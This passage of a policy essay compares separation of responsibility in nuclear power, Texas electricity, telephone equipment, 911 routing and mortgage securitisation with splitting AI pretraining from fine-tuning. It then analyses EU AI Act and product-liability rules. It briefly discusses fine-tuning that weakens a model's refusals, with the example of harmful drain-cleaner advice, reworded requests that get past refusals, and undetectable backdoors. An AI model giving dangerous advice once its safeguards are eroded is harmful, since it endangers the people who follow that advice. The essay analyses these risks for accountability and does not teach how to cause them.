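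This is strong evidence against the claim that separation always harms safety. But the sales also ended the plants' regulated prices, brought in new managers, and moved many plants into companies that ran several reactors and could share what they learned. These changes may explain more of the improvement than separation itself does. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, adds that the sales explain only part of the rise in American reactors' reliability, and that American plants substantially outperform those in other highly developed economies, so something besides ownership must matter too.

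The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, continued to oversee the plants, keeping inspectors there, and had to approve each transfer of an operating licence. The buyer took over the reactor, its records and the duty to operate it safely, so there was no new uncertainty about who was responsible. The industry also shared reports of faults through an organisation it had set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

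An owner's financial reason to avoid shutdowns may not last. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman noted that American reactors were ageing and some might struggle to stay profitable. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has less future income to protect, so the regulator would have to do more.

### Texas in February 2021

Electricity in Texas depends on companies that produce, process and transport natural gas, and on others that burn it to generate electricity, carry the power to homes or sell it to customers. In most of the state, the law has separated generation, power lines and retail sales since 2002. A non-profit organisation, ERCOT, balances supply and demand on the grid but owns no power plants. The state's utility commission regulates electricity, while a different agency, the Railroad Commission, regulates gas.

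In February 2021 extreme cold increased demand for heating just as power plants and gas equipment froze. ERCOT ordered local wires companies to cut off customers to stop the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and more than 200 died.

That November, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, published a joint inquiry covering Texas and neighbouring states. Frozen equipment caused 44% of the unplanned failures and output reductions at generating units, and fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused another 31%. In 81% of the failures from freezing, the temperature was still above the minimum the unit was supposed to withstand.

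FERC and NERC had recommended better preparation after a similar storm in 2011, but power companies could ignore the advice because no federal standard required them to protect their plants from the cold. NERC also had no authority over gas wells and processing plants. The inquiry therefore recommended mandatory standards for generators and called on legislators and regulators to require gas companies to prepare as well.

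The separate companies also lacked information about one another. Many gas facilities need electricity to run, but most of the facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the wires companies' lists of customers to protect. Some wires companies therefore cut power to facilities that supplied fuel to power plants, which further reduced the supply of electricity. Many generators had bought gas or pipeline space on terms that allowed interruptions, so contracts didn't solve the problem.

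It is harder to say how much of this was due to separation. Gas producers and power plants mostly had different owners before 2002 too, so there is no clear earlier period to compare with. The inquiry found 26 generating units with no plan for winter weather in ERCOT's area, but also 49 in the Southwest Power Pool, a region to the north where integrated utilities own much of the generation. That region had much shorter blackouts, partly because it could import more power from its neighbours.

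A later storm gives more reason for doubt, because it showed that integrated companies can also fail to prepare. In December 2022 two large integrated utilities, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, had to cut off customers, while ERCOT did not. Texas had by then passed a law requiring power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather, though the second storm was also less severe there.

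Texas also shows the limits of the financial incentive that may have helped at nuclear plants. During the 2021 crisis, wholesale electricity reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so a 500-megawatt plant that kept running could earn $4.5 million an hour, but many owners had not prepared. A company may reasonably doubt that it will recover the cost of protecting a plant against a once-in-ten-years storm, especially if its gas supplier might fail anyway.

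### Conditions that seem to matter

Where the law divides an industry seems to matter more than how many companies it creates. When a utility sold a nuclear plant, one company still controlled everything inside the plant. British privatisation made different companies responsible for the wheel and the rail, although the safety of each depended on the other. Texas gas producers and power generators were similarly dependent on each other.

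This is a reason to treat the proposals for AI differently from one another. Forcing cloud companies to sell their model businesses would resemble the nuclear sales in one important respect, because the same developer could still train and test a model's refusals. Splitting pretraining from post-training would be more like dividing wheel from rail, because whether refusals last depends on both the pretrainer's work and the modifier's data, as it did with the hardware shop's assistant.

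Where two companies must share a risk, the law should name one that has to check the combined result. For a fine-tuned model, that would usually be the company that fine-tunes it, since it can test the model after fine-tuning. That company also needs people who understand the tests. Railtrack had the legal duty to supervise its contractor, but some of its managers couldn't follow the technical discussions. A start-up that signs a promise to test its model may also lack people who understand the tests.

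A regulator needs the power to require precautions and enough knowledge to see what each company depends on. Nuclear companies faced binding rules, whereas Texas generators mostly received advice. Britain's railways had a safety regulator before Hatfield, so having one is not enough. Texas also showed that companies need to exchange certain information before an emergency. A wires company needs a list of the gas facilities that keep power plants running, and a pretrainer that hosts a model needs to know which customers use it in hospitals before switching it off.

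### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew where each of about 100 reactors was and could examine a buyer before the sale. Unlike a power plant, a model can be copied and altered by strangers once its pretrainer publishes the weights, so nobody can approve every transfer or place an inspector with every user. The nuclear comparison is much more useful for a model that stays on its owner's computers, where the owner can identify customers and withdraw access.

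AI companies also have to guard against people who want to cause harm. A railway has to guard against sabotage, but it doesn't normally give passengers a tool that some of them could adapt to attack strangers. Hausman's results are therefore better evidence about ordinary faults than about deliberate misuse. An owner loses money by ignoring faults, but may lose none by ignoring misuse.

Railways and reactors also change slowly enough to study. Evans had 27 years of accident data from before privatisation and knew how far trains had travelled. AI companies do not publish comparable figures for how many tasks their systems complete and how many cause harm, so nobody can yet repeat Evans's calculation to compare integrated companies with separated ones.

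## What separation did to responsibility in telecoms and banking

Telephone and banking regulators spent decades deciding who answers for a fault when several companies share the work. The three main remedies they tried were a technical standard at the point where two companies' equipment meets, a rule that makes a seller keep part of the risk, and a duty that a company can't pass to its suppliers.

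### AT&T's case for one responsible company

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network and made most of the telephones. Their terms of service barred customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied, and the company could cut off anyone who did.

AT&T defended this rule as a way to protect the network. *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), a decision by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, sets out the argument. AT&T claimed it needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part because it had to build, run and improve the network. It argued that outside equipment would divide responsibility for making sure each part worked, and would slow improvements because its makers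 would resist any change that made their products obsolete. Much the same argument now supports letting one AI company run every stage.

The first successful challenge came from the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The FCC sided with AT&T because the cup could muffle the caller's voice. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Hush-a-Phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956) because the muffling affected only the two people on the call, and a caller could produce the same effect by cupping a hand round the mouthpiece. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

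The company had waited almost eight years for this ruling, and some of its distributors had stopped selling the cup. It seemed unfair to the court that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the regulator objected, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

The Carterfone went a step further by linking a telephone to a two-way radio. A radio operator placed the handset in a cradle, which passed sound between the phone and the radio without a direct electrical connection. The FCC found that the device did no harm, and that AT&T had not shown that it needed to ban harmless devices to look after the network. It pointed out that nobody expects a single supplier to make every part of a space probe. Telephone companies could still block equipment that did cause harm, and could set reasonable standards for the rest. If they later improved the network and changed the standards, owners of older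 devices would have to adapt them or stop using them.

### How a tested interface replaced common ownership

AT&T then allowed outside equipment, but only through a protective device that customers had to get from the telephone company. About 1.16 million of these devices were in use by July 1978, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

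AT&T had reason to worry about uncontrolled attachment. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that it would harm the network, for example through hazardous voltages, excessively strong signals or faulty dialling signals. The panel included managers from AT&T and Bell Laboratories as well as equipment makers. But the panel also found that engineers could describe each kind of harm precisely enough for other competent people to prevent it. It concluded that AT&T's protective devices would work, and so would a programme of technical standards and certification, provided it was enforced and also covered installation and maintenance.

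State regulators mostly opposed outside equipment, partly because income from AT&T's own equipment helped keep household bills down. In April 1973 their national association and 17 state commissions published a study of 1,523 equipment problems and concluded that customers' equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. A count of faults in fine-tuned models would be just as hard to interpret without a similar count for the models they came from. Customers' equipment was still connected through protective devices at the time, so the FCC's finding couldn't show what would happen without them.

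A design error in an answering machine made by Phone-Mate meant that it could harm the telephone network in some circumstances, although the FCC had assumed that a machine running on four batteries could not. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit, and Phone-Mate built it into every machine. This hinted that a device's maker could protect the network without AT&T owning the device.

In October 1975 the FCC issued rules that let a manufacturer register a type of telephone or other equipment by showing that it met the technical specifications. Customers could then plug it directly into the network. Telephone companies had to register their own equipment too. The Fourth Circuit upheld the rules in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), but one judge dissented. The Bell System had estimated that including its own equipment would cost $300 million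 in the first year, then lowered the estimate to $94 million after the FCC changed the programme. The dissenting judge complained that the FCC had never examined either figure. Bell's telephones had also been on the network for about a century without needing registration. The objection about cost is fair, but exempting Bell's equipment would have let AT&T apply stricter standards to its competitors than to itself.

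The rules have since become much shorter. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles and left most of the detail to the industry. The version in force in June 2026, in the eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, the government's online edition of the regulations, recognises only four kinds of harm:

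- electrical danger to the telephone company's staff
- damage to its equipment
- faults in its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the equipment's user and the person at the other end of the call

The last of these turns the Hush-A-Phone ruling into a technical rule. A telephone company can disconnect equipment that causes one of these harms, or is about to. It must warn the customer first if practicable. Otherwise, it can act at once, but must then promptly tell the customer, give them a chance to fix the problem, and explain how to complain to the FCC.

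These rules divided responsibility at the telephone socket. The telephone company looks after the network on its side, and the manufacturer answers for what its equipment sends through the socket. Neither has to understand the other's design. If a telephone sends too strong a signal, an engineer can measure it at the socket and work out who has to fix it. This is how the industry avoided much of the confusion AT&T had predicted. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI* also credits the change with bringing in the fax machine and the computer modem, and notes that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972.

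### An interface standard for AI models

Lawrence, who wrote as policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, suggests that standard interfaces could also help companies that build applications on a few large AI models. The comparison with the telephone network is closest when a deployer rents a model and only sends it requests and receives answers, much as a customer can plug in a telephone without rewiring the network.

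Under such a standard, the pretrainer would publish a short list of harms that justify cutting a customer off, and its own products would have to meet the same conditions as everyone else's. Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting off Windsurf would not have justified disconnection under this standard. The disconnection procedure would let the pretrainer act immediately against a dangerous customer but give a wrongly disconnected competitor a right to complain, which would ease the main difficulty with a neutrality law.

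A regulator could check part of this by sending test requests through a deployer's product to see whether the filters work, and by finding out whether an agent can delete files without approval. But a telephone that passes a voltage test today will almost certainly pass it tomorrow, whereas a model can refuse a dangerous request and then answer it when it's reworded. Lawrence also points out that a telephone network only carries what people say, while a model produces the content itself. Certification under a standard could show that certain controls are present and working, but not that every answer will be safe.

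Fine-tuning is a harder case because it changes the model itself, which is more like letting a customer rewire the telephone exchange. The eCFR has a useful rule for modified equipment, though. If somebody alters a registered telephone without working under the authority of the company responsible for it, that person becomes responsible for meeting the standards, or the importer does if the alteration takes place abroad. An AI version of this rule would make company B responsible for retesting its customer-service model, even if company A's original had passed every test.

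Checking who trained a model last would be easy if the model stayed on the pretrainer's computers, because the pretrainer would have a record. With open weights, checking would be much harder, and the pretrainer could not cut off the model the way a phone company can disconnect equipment from its network.

### The night that emergency calls failed

An interface standard works best when both companies can see a fault at the boundary. In April 2014 a fault inside a subcontractor's software stopped emergency calls in parts of seven American states, and most of the companies and call centres involved couldn't see what had happened.

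The FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014) found that more than 11 million people were at risk for up to six hours of not being able to reach 911. Over 6,600 calls never reached the 81 affected call centres. Nobody appears to have died. The outage was worst in Washington State, where every county had problems.

Washington had hired the telephone company CenturyLink to run its 911 service, and CenturyLink had hired a specialist, Intrado, to route the calls. At Intrado's centre in Colorado, a program used a running count to number each call bound for an older type of line. Intrado's programmers had set a maximum for the count, and just before midnight on 9 April the count reached it. The program stopped assigning lines, so those calls did not go through.

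Intrado had a second centre in Miami that could have taken over immediately, but the system didn't detect the failure and never switched. It raised several thousand alarms, all marked as minor, and the staff didn't realise how serious they were. CenturyLink told Intrado about the trouble at around 1 a.m., after call centres complained. Engineers at both companies then lost time on an outage in Oregon that turned out to be unrelated. Intrado found the cause at about 6 a.m. and moved the calls to Miami, which restored service almost at once.

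Washington's call centres had no contract with Intrado, so they rang CenturyLink, which couldn't fix Intrado's software. Some waited on hold for half an hour. Frontier, another telephone company, couldn't see into either company's systems when its Washington customers dialled 911 and got a busy signal. Part of northern California got its 911 service from Verizon Business, which also used Intrado. Officials at the call centres there first learned of the outage when FCC investigators contacted them. Intrado later argued that its confidentiality obligations to different customers prevented it from giving the FCC or the call centres a full account.

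Two separate companies did much better. Comcast carried some of the calls in Washington, and a contractor called TCS told it where to send them. Normally, the call centre that received each of these calls asked TCS for the caller's address. That night TCS's system detected far fewer address requests than calls and raised an alarm, and the two companies sent Comcast's calls to a backup centre. They only needed to know that calls weren't arriving, not what had gone wrong in Colorado. Intrado has since added a similar alarm, which compares the calls it completes with the calls it receives.

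The investigators decided that CenturyLink had been in the best position to judge and monitor the risk from its contractor. They recommended that companies in its position oversee subcontractors closely enough to stay in control. David Simpson, who ran the FCC's public safety bureau, had already told state regulators in July that telephone companies would be fully accountable even when a third party caused the failure, according to TRDaily's *FCC Promises to Hold 911 Providers Accountable for Outages*. In settlements announced by the FCC, CenturyLink agreed to pay $16 million, and Intrado, the contractor whose software had failed, agreed to pay $1.4 million.

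I would be wrong to treat this outage as simple evidence against separation.

The investigators said they could not tell whether subcontracting was a problem everywhere. The outage spread so far because routing for several states depended on two centres, and an integrated company might also have concentrated its routing to save money. Separation probably did more to prolong the outage than to spread it. The FCC blamed the outage's length on Intrado's poor alarms and on poor communication between Intrado and the companies that had hired it.

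### Lending money in order to sell the loan

A bank that keeps a mortgage for 30 years loses money if the borrower stops paying. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders instead sold their mortgages within months. The buyers pooled thousands of loans and sold investors the right to the repayments, a practice called securitisation. A lender that expected to sell had less reason to check whether a borrower's job was secure or the stated income was true, because investors mostly saw only standard figures such as the credit score.

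Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig tested whether lenders became less careful in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010). They used a rule of thumb in the mortgage market that made loans easier to sell if the borrower had a credit score of at least 620. A borrower who scores 621 should be very slightly safer than one who scores 619. If loans just above 620 default more often than loans just below it, the likely reason is that lenders checked those borrowers less carefully.

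The study covered subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers, and the effect appeared in loans with little paperwork from the borrower. More than twice as many securitised loans fell just above the line as just below it, and those just above defaulted about 10% to 25% more often. If 10% of the loans just below the line failed, between 11% and 12.5% of those just above it would. Keys and colleagues found no such gap where borrowers had fully documented their finances. This fits their explanation, because a lender's own enquiries matter less when the paperwork is complete.

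Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). They argued that the line at 620 came from guidelines in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large government-backed mortgage buyers, told lenders to look more closely at applicants below that score. Lenders might then have followed the same rule for every loan, including those they meant to keep. Bubb and Kaufman found that both the number of loans and defaults jumped at the line even where the share of loans sold did not. In those cases, a greater chance of selling the loan can't explain the extra defaults.

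Keys, Seru and Vig had defended their view in a 2012 paper. It found that the ease of selling also depended on how quickly a lender could sell, and that both the share sold and the speed of sale affected screening in the subprime market. Because of the dispute, the 10% to 25% gap is weaker evidence about the effect of selling loans than it first appears. Still, both sides think lenders checked less carefully above 620. An AI standard with a pass mark could have the same effect. If a base model must refuse 95% of a set of dangerous requests to pass, a pretrainer whose model refuses 96% may stop looking for problems.

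### Making the seller keep part of the risk

Congress decided that lenders and the companies that packaged their loans had too little at stake. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and a rule that six federal agencies adopted in 2014, a company that securitises loans generally has to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The rule restricts selling or hedging that share, and it exempts some safer mortgages from the requirement.

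The 5% can take different forms, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a company securitises $100 million of loans.

| What the company keeps | Its loss if the loans lose $4 million | Its loss if they lose $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of every part of the pool | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The first $5 million of losses | $4 million | $5 million |

A company that takes the first losses has a much stronger reason to check the loans, at least until the losses pass $5 million.

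A similar rule for AI would stop a pretrainer from using contracts to move all its liability to modifiers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model causes a $10 million loss, and that a $200,000 test by the pretrainer would reduce this to 5%. The test is worth doing, because it cuts the expected loss by $500,000. But a pretrainer that keeps 5% of the liability would save only $25,000 by running it. If it kept the first $1 million of any loss, it would still save only $50,000. The test would pay for itself only if the pretrainer kept at least the first $4 million. A modest share can influence a mortgage lender because mortgage losses are common and fairly small. Serious AI accidents are likely to be rarer and larger, so a pretrainer would need to keep a much bigger share.

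A regulator could check this fairly easily by reading the contracts and insurance policies, although it would also have to look for side agreements that passed the risk to someone else. Deciding whether to allow insurance at all would be harder. An insurer might demand better testing, but a policy that covered everything at a flat premium would remove much of the reason to test.

The rule also works only if a company already bears some liability. In 2018 a federal appeals court exempted the managers of certain loan funds because they chose loans on the open market and had never owned them, so they had no risk to retain. A pretrainer that owes nothing for its customers' accidents would be in much the same position. So would many publishers of open weights, unless the law first made them liable or required them to set money aside. An equivalent rule for modifiers would have them keep part of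 the liability for their own training when they sell the model to a deployer.

### Ring-fencing

After the financial crisis, Britain separated essential retail banking from most investment banking so that people could still get at their money if the investment bank failed. Since 2019, its largest retail banks have had to keep household deposits and everyday payments in a legally separate company with its own board and capital. This arrangement, called ring-fencing, is milder than structural separation because one group can still own both businesses.

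An AI company could similarly separate the systems that serve hospitals from those on which it tests its most dangerous models. A regulator could check for shared passwords, networks and staff. The separation might protect customers from a research accident, but it wouldn't make the research safer for outsiders such as Hugging Face.

### Synapse and the missing records

Synapse, a San Francisco start-up, connected financial apps to banks. A customer of a savings app such as Yotta might never have heard of Synapse or the bank that held their deposit. The banks often kept many customers' money in shared accounts, and Synapse recorded how much belonged to each person.

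Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, lost access to Synapse's systems and froze payments. More than 100,000 people were locked out of about $265 million. A court-appointed trustee compared the records and estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. The banks disagreed about which of them should have held the missing money. Federal deposit insurance didn't help, because it pays when a bank fails, and none of the banks had.

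American bank supervisors had said in joint guidance the year before that a bank hiring another company to do some of its work remains as responsible for obeying the law and operating safely as if it had done the work itself. This principle didn't protect Synapse's customers, because the banks couldn't say with confidence whose money they held. In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a more specific rule that would require banks with such shared accounts to have direct access to the records of who owned what, and to make sure every day that the totals matched.

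### A duty that an AI company could not hand on

The same principle would make a modifier answerable to its customers for the whole model it sells, including faults that came from the base model. A pretrainer that paid another firm to filter its data or test for dangerous abilities would answer for that firm's mistakes. Either company could still try to recover any compensation it paid from its supplier, but it could not turn an injured person away by telling them to claim from someone else.

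Supervisors can check some of what this would take. They can read a contract to see whether the modifier has a right to hear about faults in the base model, and whether confidentiality terms would stop its supplier from explaining an accident, as Intrado said its contracts did. They can ask which version of the model gave a particular answer. If nobody can tell them, the company has a problem like Synapse's. They can also hold a drill in which the company works without its supplier's model for a day. For the model that DoorDash can't replace quickly, the drill would probably mean switching off the service or having people do the work.

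Because no inspection can rule out a backdoor, a modifier with this duty would accept some risks it couldn't detect. It might pay more for a well-documented model, or insist that the pretrainer share the cost of hidden faults. A small modifier might get neither, and could be unable to pay damages anyway.

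## Who answers under European law

In the European Union, the AI Act sets out what companies must do to prevent harm, and regulators can fine those that don't comply. A new Product Liability Directive determines whom an injured person can sue. The two laws divide responsibility between companies differently, so a company that modifies a model can have almost no duties under the Act and still be liable for a victim's whole loss under the Directive.

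### Roles under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, that contains a model. The company that puts either one on the European market under its own name is its provider. The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than it is used elsewhere in this debate, to mean an organisation that uses a system in its work, such as a hospital. A company that builds a model into a product and sells it is a system provider.

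| Role in the Act | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The same |
| System provider | Tell people they are dealing with an AI; for high-risk uses, manage the risks and test the system | August 2026 for disclosure; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk uses |
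| Deployer | Disclose certain uses, such as deepfakes; for high-risk uses, follow the provider's instructions and supervise the system | The same |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

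Publishing weights under a free and open-source licence removes the duty to document a model, unless the model has systemic risk. The publisher still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A licence that requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, as some newer Chinese licences do, doesn't qualify as free and open-source. Kimi K2.5's licence is more likely to qualify, because it only requires large users to display the model's name, and the Commission accepts conditions that ensure attribution.

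A pretrainer outside Europe can avoid being the model's provider by clearly excluding the European market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The Act doesn't specify how much a company has to change a model before it becomes the provider of the result. In the guidelines, the Commission says this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

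The Commission chose a proportion so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. A modifier that updates the whole model therefore uses a third of the original compute when it trains on about a third as much data as the pretrainer did.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed figure instead. If the base model has systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

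These figures can be much stricter than the normal rule. Suppose a pretrainer used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier that knew this could use about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before becoming a provider, but one that didn't know would become a provider at the fixed figure, which is about a fiftieth of that. A pretrainer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise avoid.

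A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. However, if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect those risks.

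The threshold doesn't apply when a provider trains its own model further. The Commission treats everything the provider does from the start of the main pretraining run onwards as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The provider still has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

Keeping later training within the same company may delay its duties under the AI Act. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission's guidelines apply this deadline to a model's whole life. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Read literally, the guidelines would give the company until 2027 for GPT-4o and every later model it built on it, including the GPT-5 series, whether or not OpenAI relies on this. An unrelated company that did the same training on GPT-4o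 in late 2025 would have been the provider of a new model and would have had to comply immediately.

### Composer 2 and the one-third rule

If Lee Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into Kimi K2.5. That is nine times the threshold, which is one third of the original model's compute. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's reported share of the total compute was 85%, which works out to 17 times the threshold.

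A modifier reaches the threshold when it contributes a quarter of the total compute. Cursor contributed about three-quarters, so the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the result.

It is not entirely clear which compute counts toward the threshold. For a base model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute is used to run copies of the model as they attempt tasks, and a strict reading might exclude those attempts. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if that reading excluded eight-ninths of Cursor's compute.

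If Cursor offers Composer 2 in Europe, it is therefore very likely the provider of a general-purpose model as well as of the coding tool built on it. It may also have the heavier duties, including testing the finished model and reporting serious incidents, even if Moonshot doesn't. When the Commission checks whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, it counts the compute used to train any existing weights the model was built on. Composer 2's total is four times Kimi's, so only Composer 2 would pass the threshold if Kimi took between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Giving the heavier duties to Cursor alone would then seem sensible, since Moonshot never saw the later training.

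In July 2025 the European Commission thought few modifications would reach the threshold and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Cursor released Composer 2 eight months later.

### A small fine-tuning run that weakens refusals

The rule works much less well for company B, whose fine-tuning weakened the refusals in company A's model. Suppose A trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and B trains it three times on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each. B's training then covers 15 million tokens and uses about a millionth of the original compute. To reach one third, B would have to train on five trillion tokens.

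The Commission could depart from the one-third figure, which is only an indication of a significant change. But weaker refusals don't make a model more general or more capable. They would count only if they significantly changed a systemic risk, for example by leading a very advanced model to help with biological weapons, and bad advice about drain cleaner would not meet that test.

Some duties remain:

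- If A's model has systemic risk, A must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission excuses the original provider from foreseeing very large changes, which suggests that A should foresee ordinary fine-tuning.
- If B used A's fine-tuning API, A may count as the company that modified the model. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor.
- Whichever company provides the finished assistant has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI.

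None of these requires B to compare the model's refusals before and after training. If A's model has no systemic risk and A published it under a free licence, A doesn't have to give B documentation that might warn it. This is a gap because B is best placed to notice the damage.

A duty to retest safeguards before offering a modified model to the public would be a more precise remedy than a lower compute threshold. Any threshold low enough to cover B would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including companies whose changes do no harm.

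A series of medium-sized changes can also fall outside the rule. If four companies in turn each add a fifth of the original training compute, none reaches the one-third threshold, although together they add 80%.

### High-risk uses and the line at "significant technical modification"

The Act treats ranking job applicants as a high-risk use. If B sold a system that does this, B would have to manage the system's risks and test it, however little compute B had used.

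The Act also makes a company the provider of somebody else's high-risk system if the company puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the earlier provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and to give it access for testing, unless the earlier provider clearly ruled out high-risk adaptations.

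The company that supplies the model must also agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on what information and help it will give. The rule exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Moonshot probably could not sign an agreement with every company that downloads Kimi for use in a high-risk system.

The July amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

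Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has also banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Even a provider that didn't intend its system for this purpose breaks the law if the system can foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards.

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards completely with very little compute, and it isn't clear whether this counts as a significant modification. If regulators judge by compute, providers will need safeguards that survive such fine-tuning, which publishers of open weights would struggle to supply. If regulators judge by effect, a provider could answer that the person who removed the safeguards had made a significant modification. Lawmakers accepted that corrective measures must be reasonable for the way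 a provider released its system, and gave open-source releases as an example.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, and software now counts as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Composer 2 came out too early to be covered, but a new model released in 2027 would be.

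The victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Several companies in a chain can be liable for the same injury. DataGuidance quotes the definition of a manufacturer, which includes anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others is liable too. Where the law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and increases the risk or creates a new one. The one-third rule doesn't apply here, because the Commission expressly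 limits its guidelines to the AI Act.

Liability is joint and several. A small software supplier can ask the maker of the finished product to agree not to recover a share of the damages from it, but such an agreement doesn't change the victim's claim.

Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult, so Articles 9 and 10 of the Directive help the victim. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It can presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

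The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects. But a free download can still be part of a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research probably qualifies for the exception. Moonshot has a weaker claim because it has commercial partnerships around Kimi, though the courts will have to decide.

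A manufacturer's responsibility also lasts longer if it keeps control of the product. The European Union treats a product as still within the manufacturer's control while it can supply updates, and a missing safety update can make it liable. A pretrainer that hosts its model can clearly update it, while one that published the weights can release a better version but can't make anyone install it. So the Directive may give pretrainers a small extra reason to publish the weights rather than host the model, as strict liability sometimes could under American law.

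### Applying the Directive to both examples

The Directive covers the kind of injury suffered by the hardware shop's customer, who breathed in poisonous gas after following the assistant's advice. Company C, the chain of shops, probably counts as a manufacturer if it put its name on the assistant. It couldn't defeat the claim by blaming B. The customer could also sue B, whose fine-tuned model is at least a component. A would be harder to hold liable, because it could argue that the model's refusals worked when A released it and that the defect came from B's training.

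C has one promising defence. It could argue that a recipe is only information, which isn't a product under the Directive. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim against the publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The customer would reply that an assistant is software, that people expect it to refuse dangerous requests, and that its failure to do so is a defect in how it works. The customer's argument seems better, but no court has settled the question.

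The gap in the AI Act also makes the customer's case a little harder. A breach of a mandatory safety rule would let the court presume a defect, but B broke no such rule by failing to retest the refusals. The customer would have to rely on one of the other presumptions.

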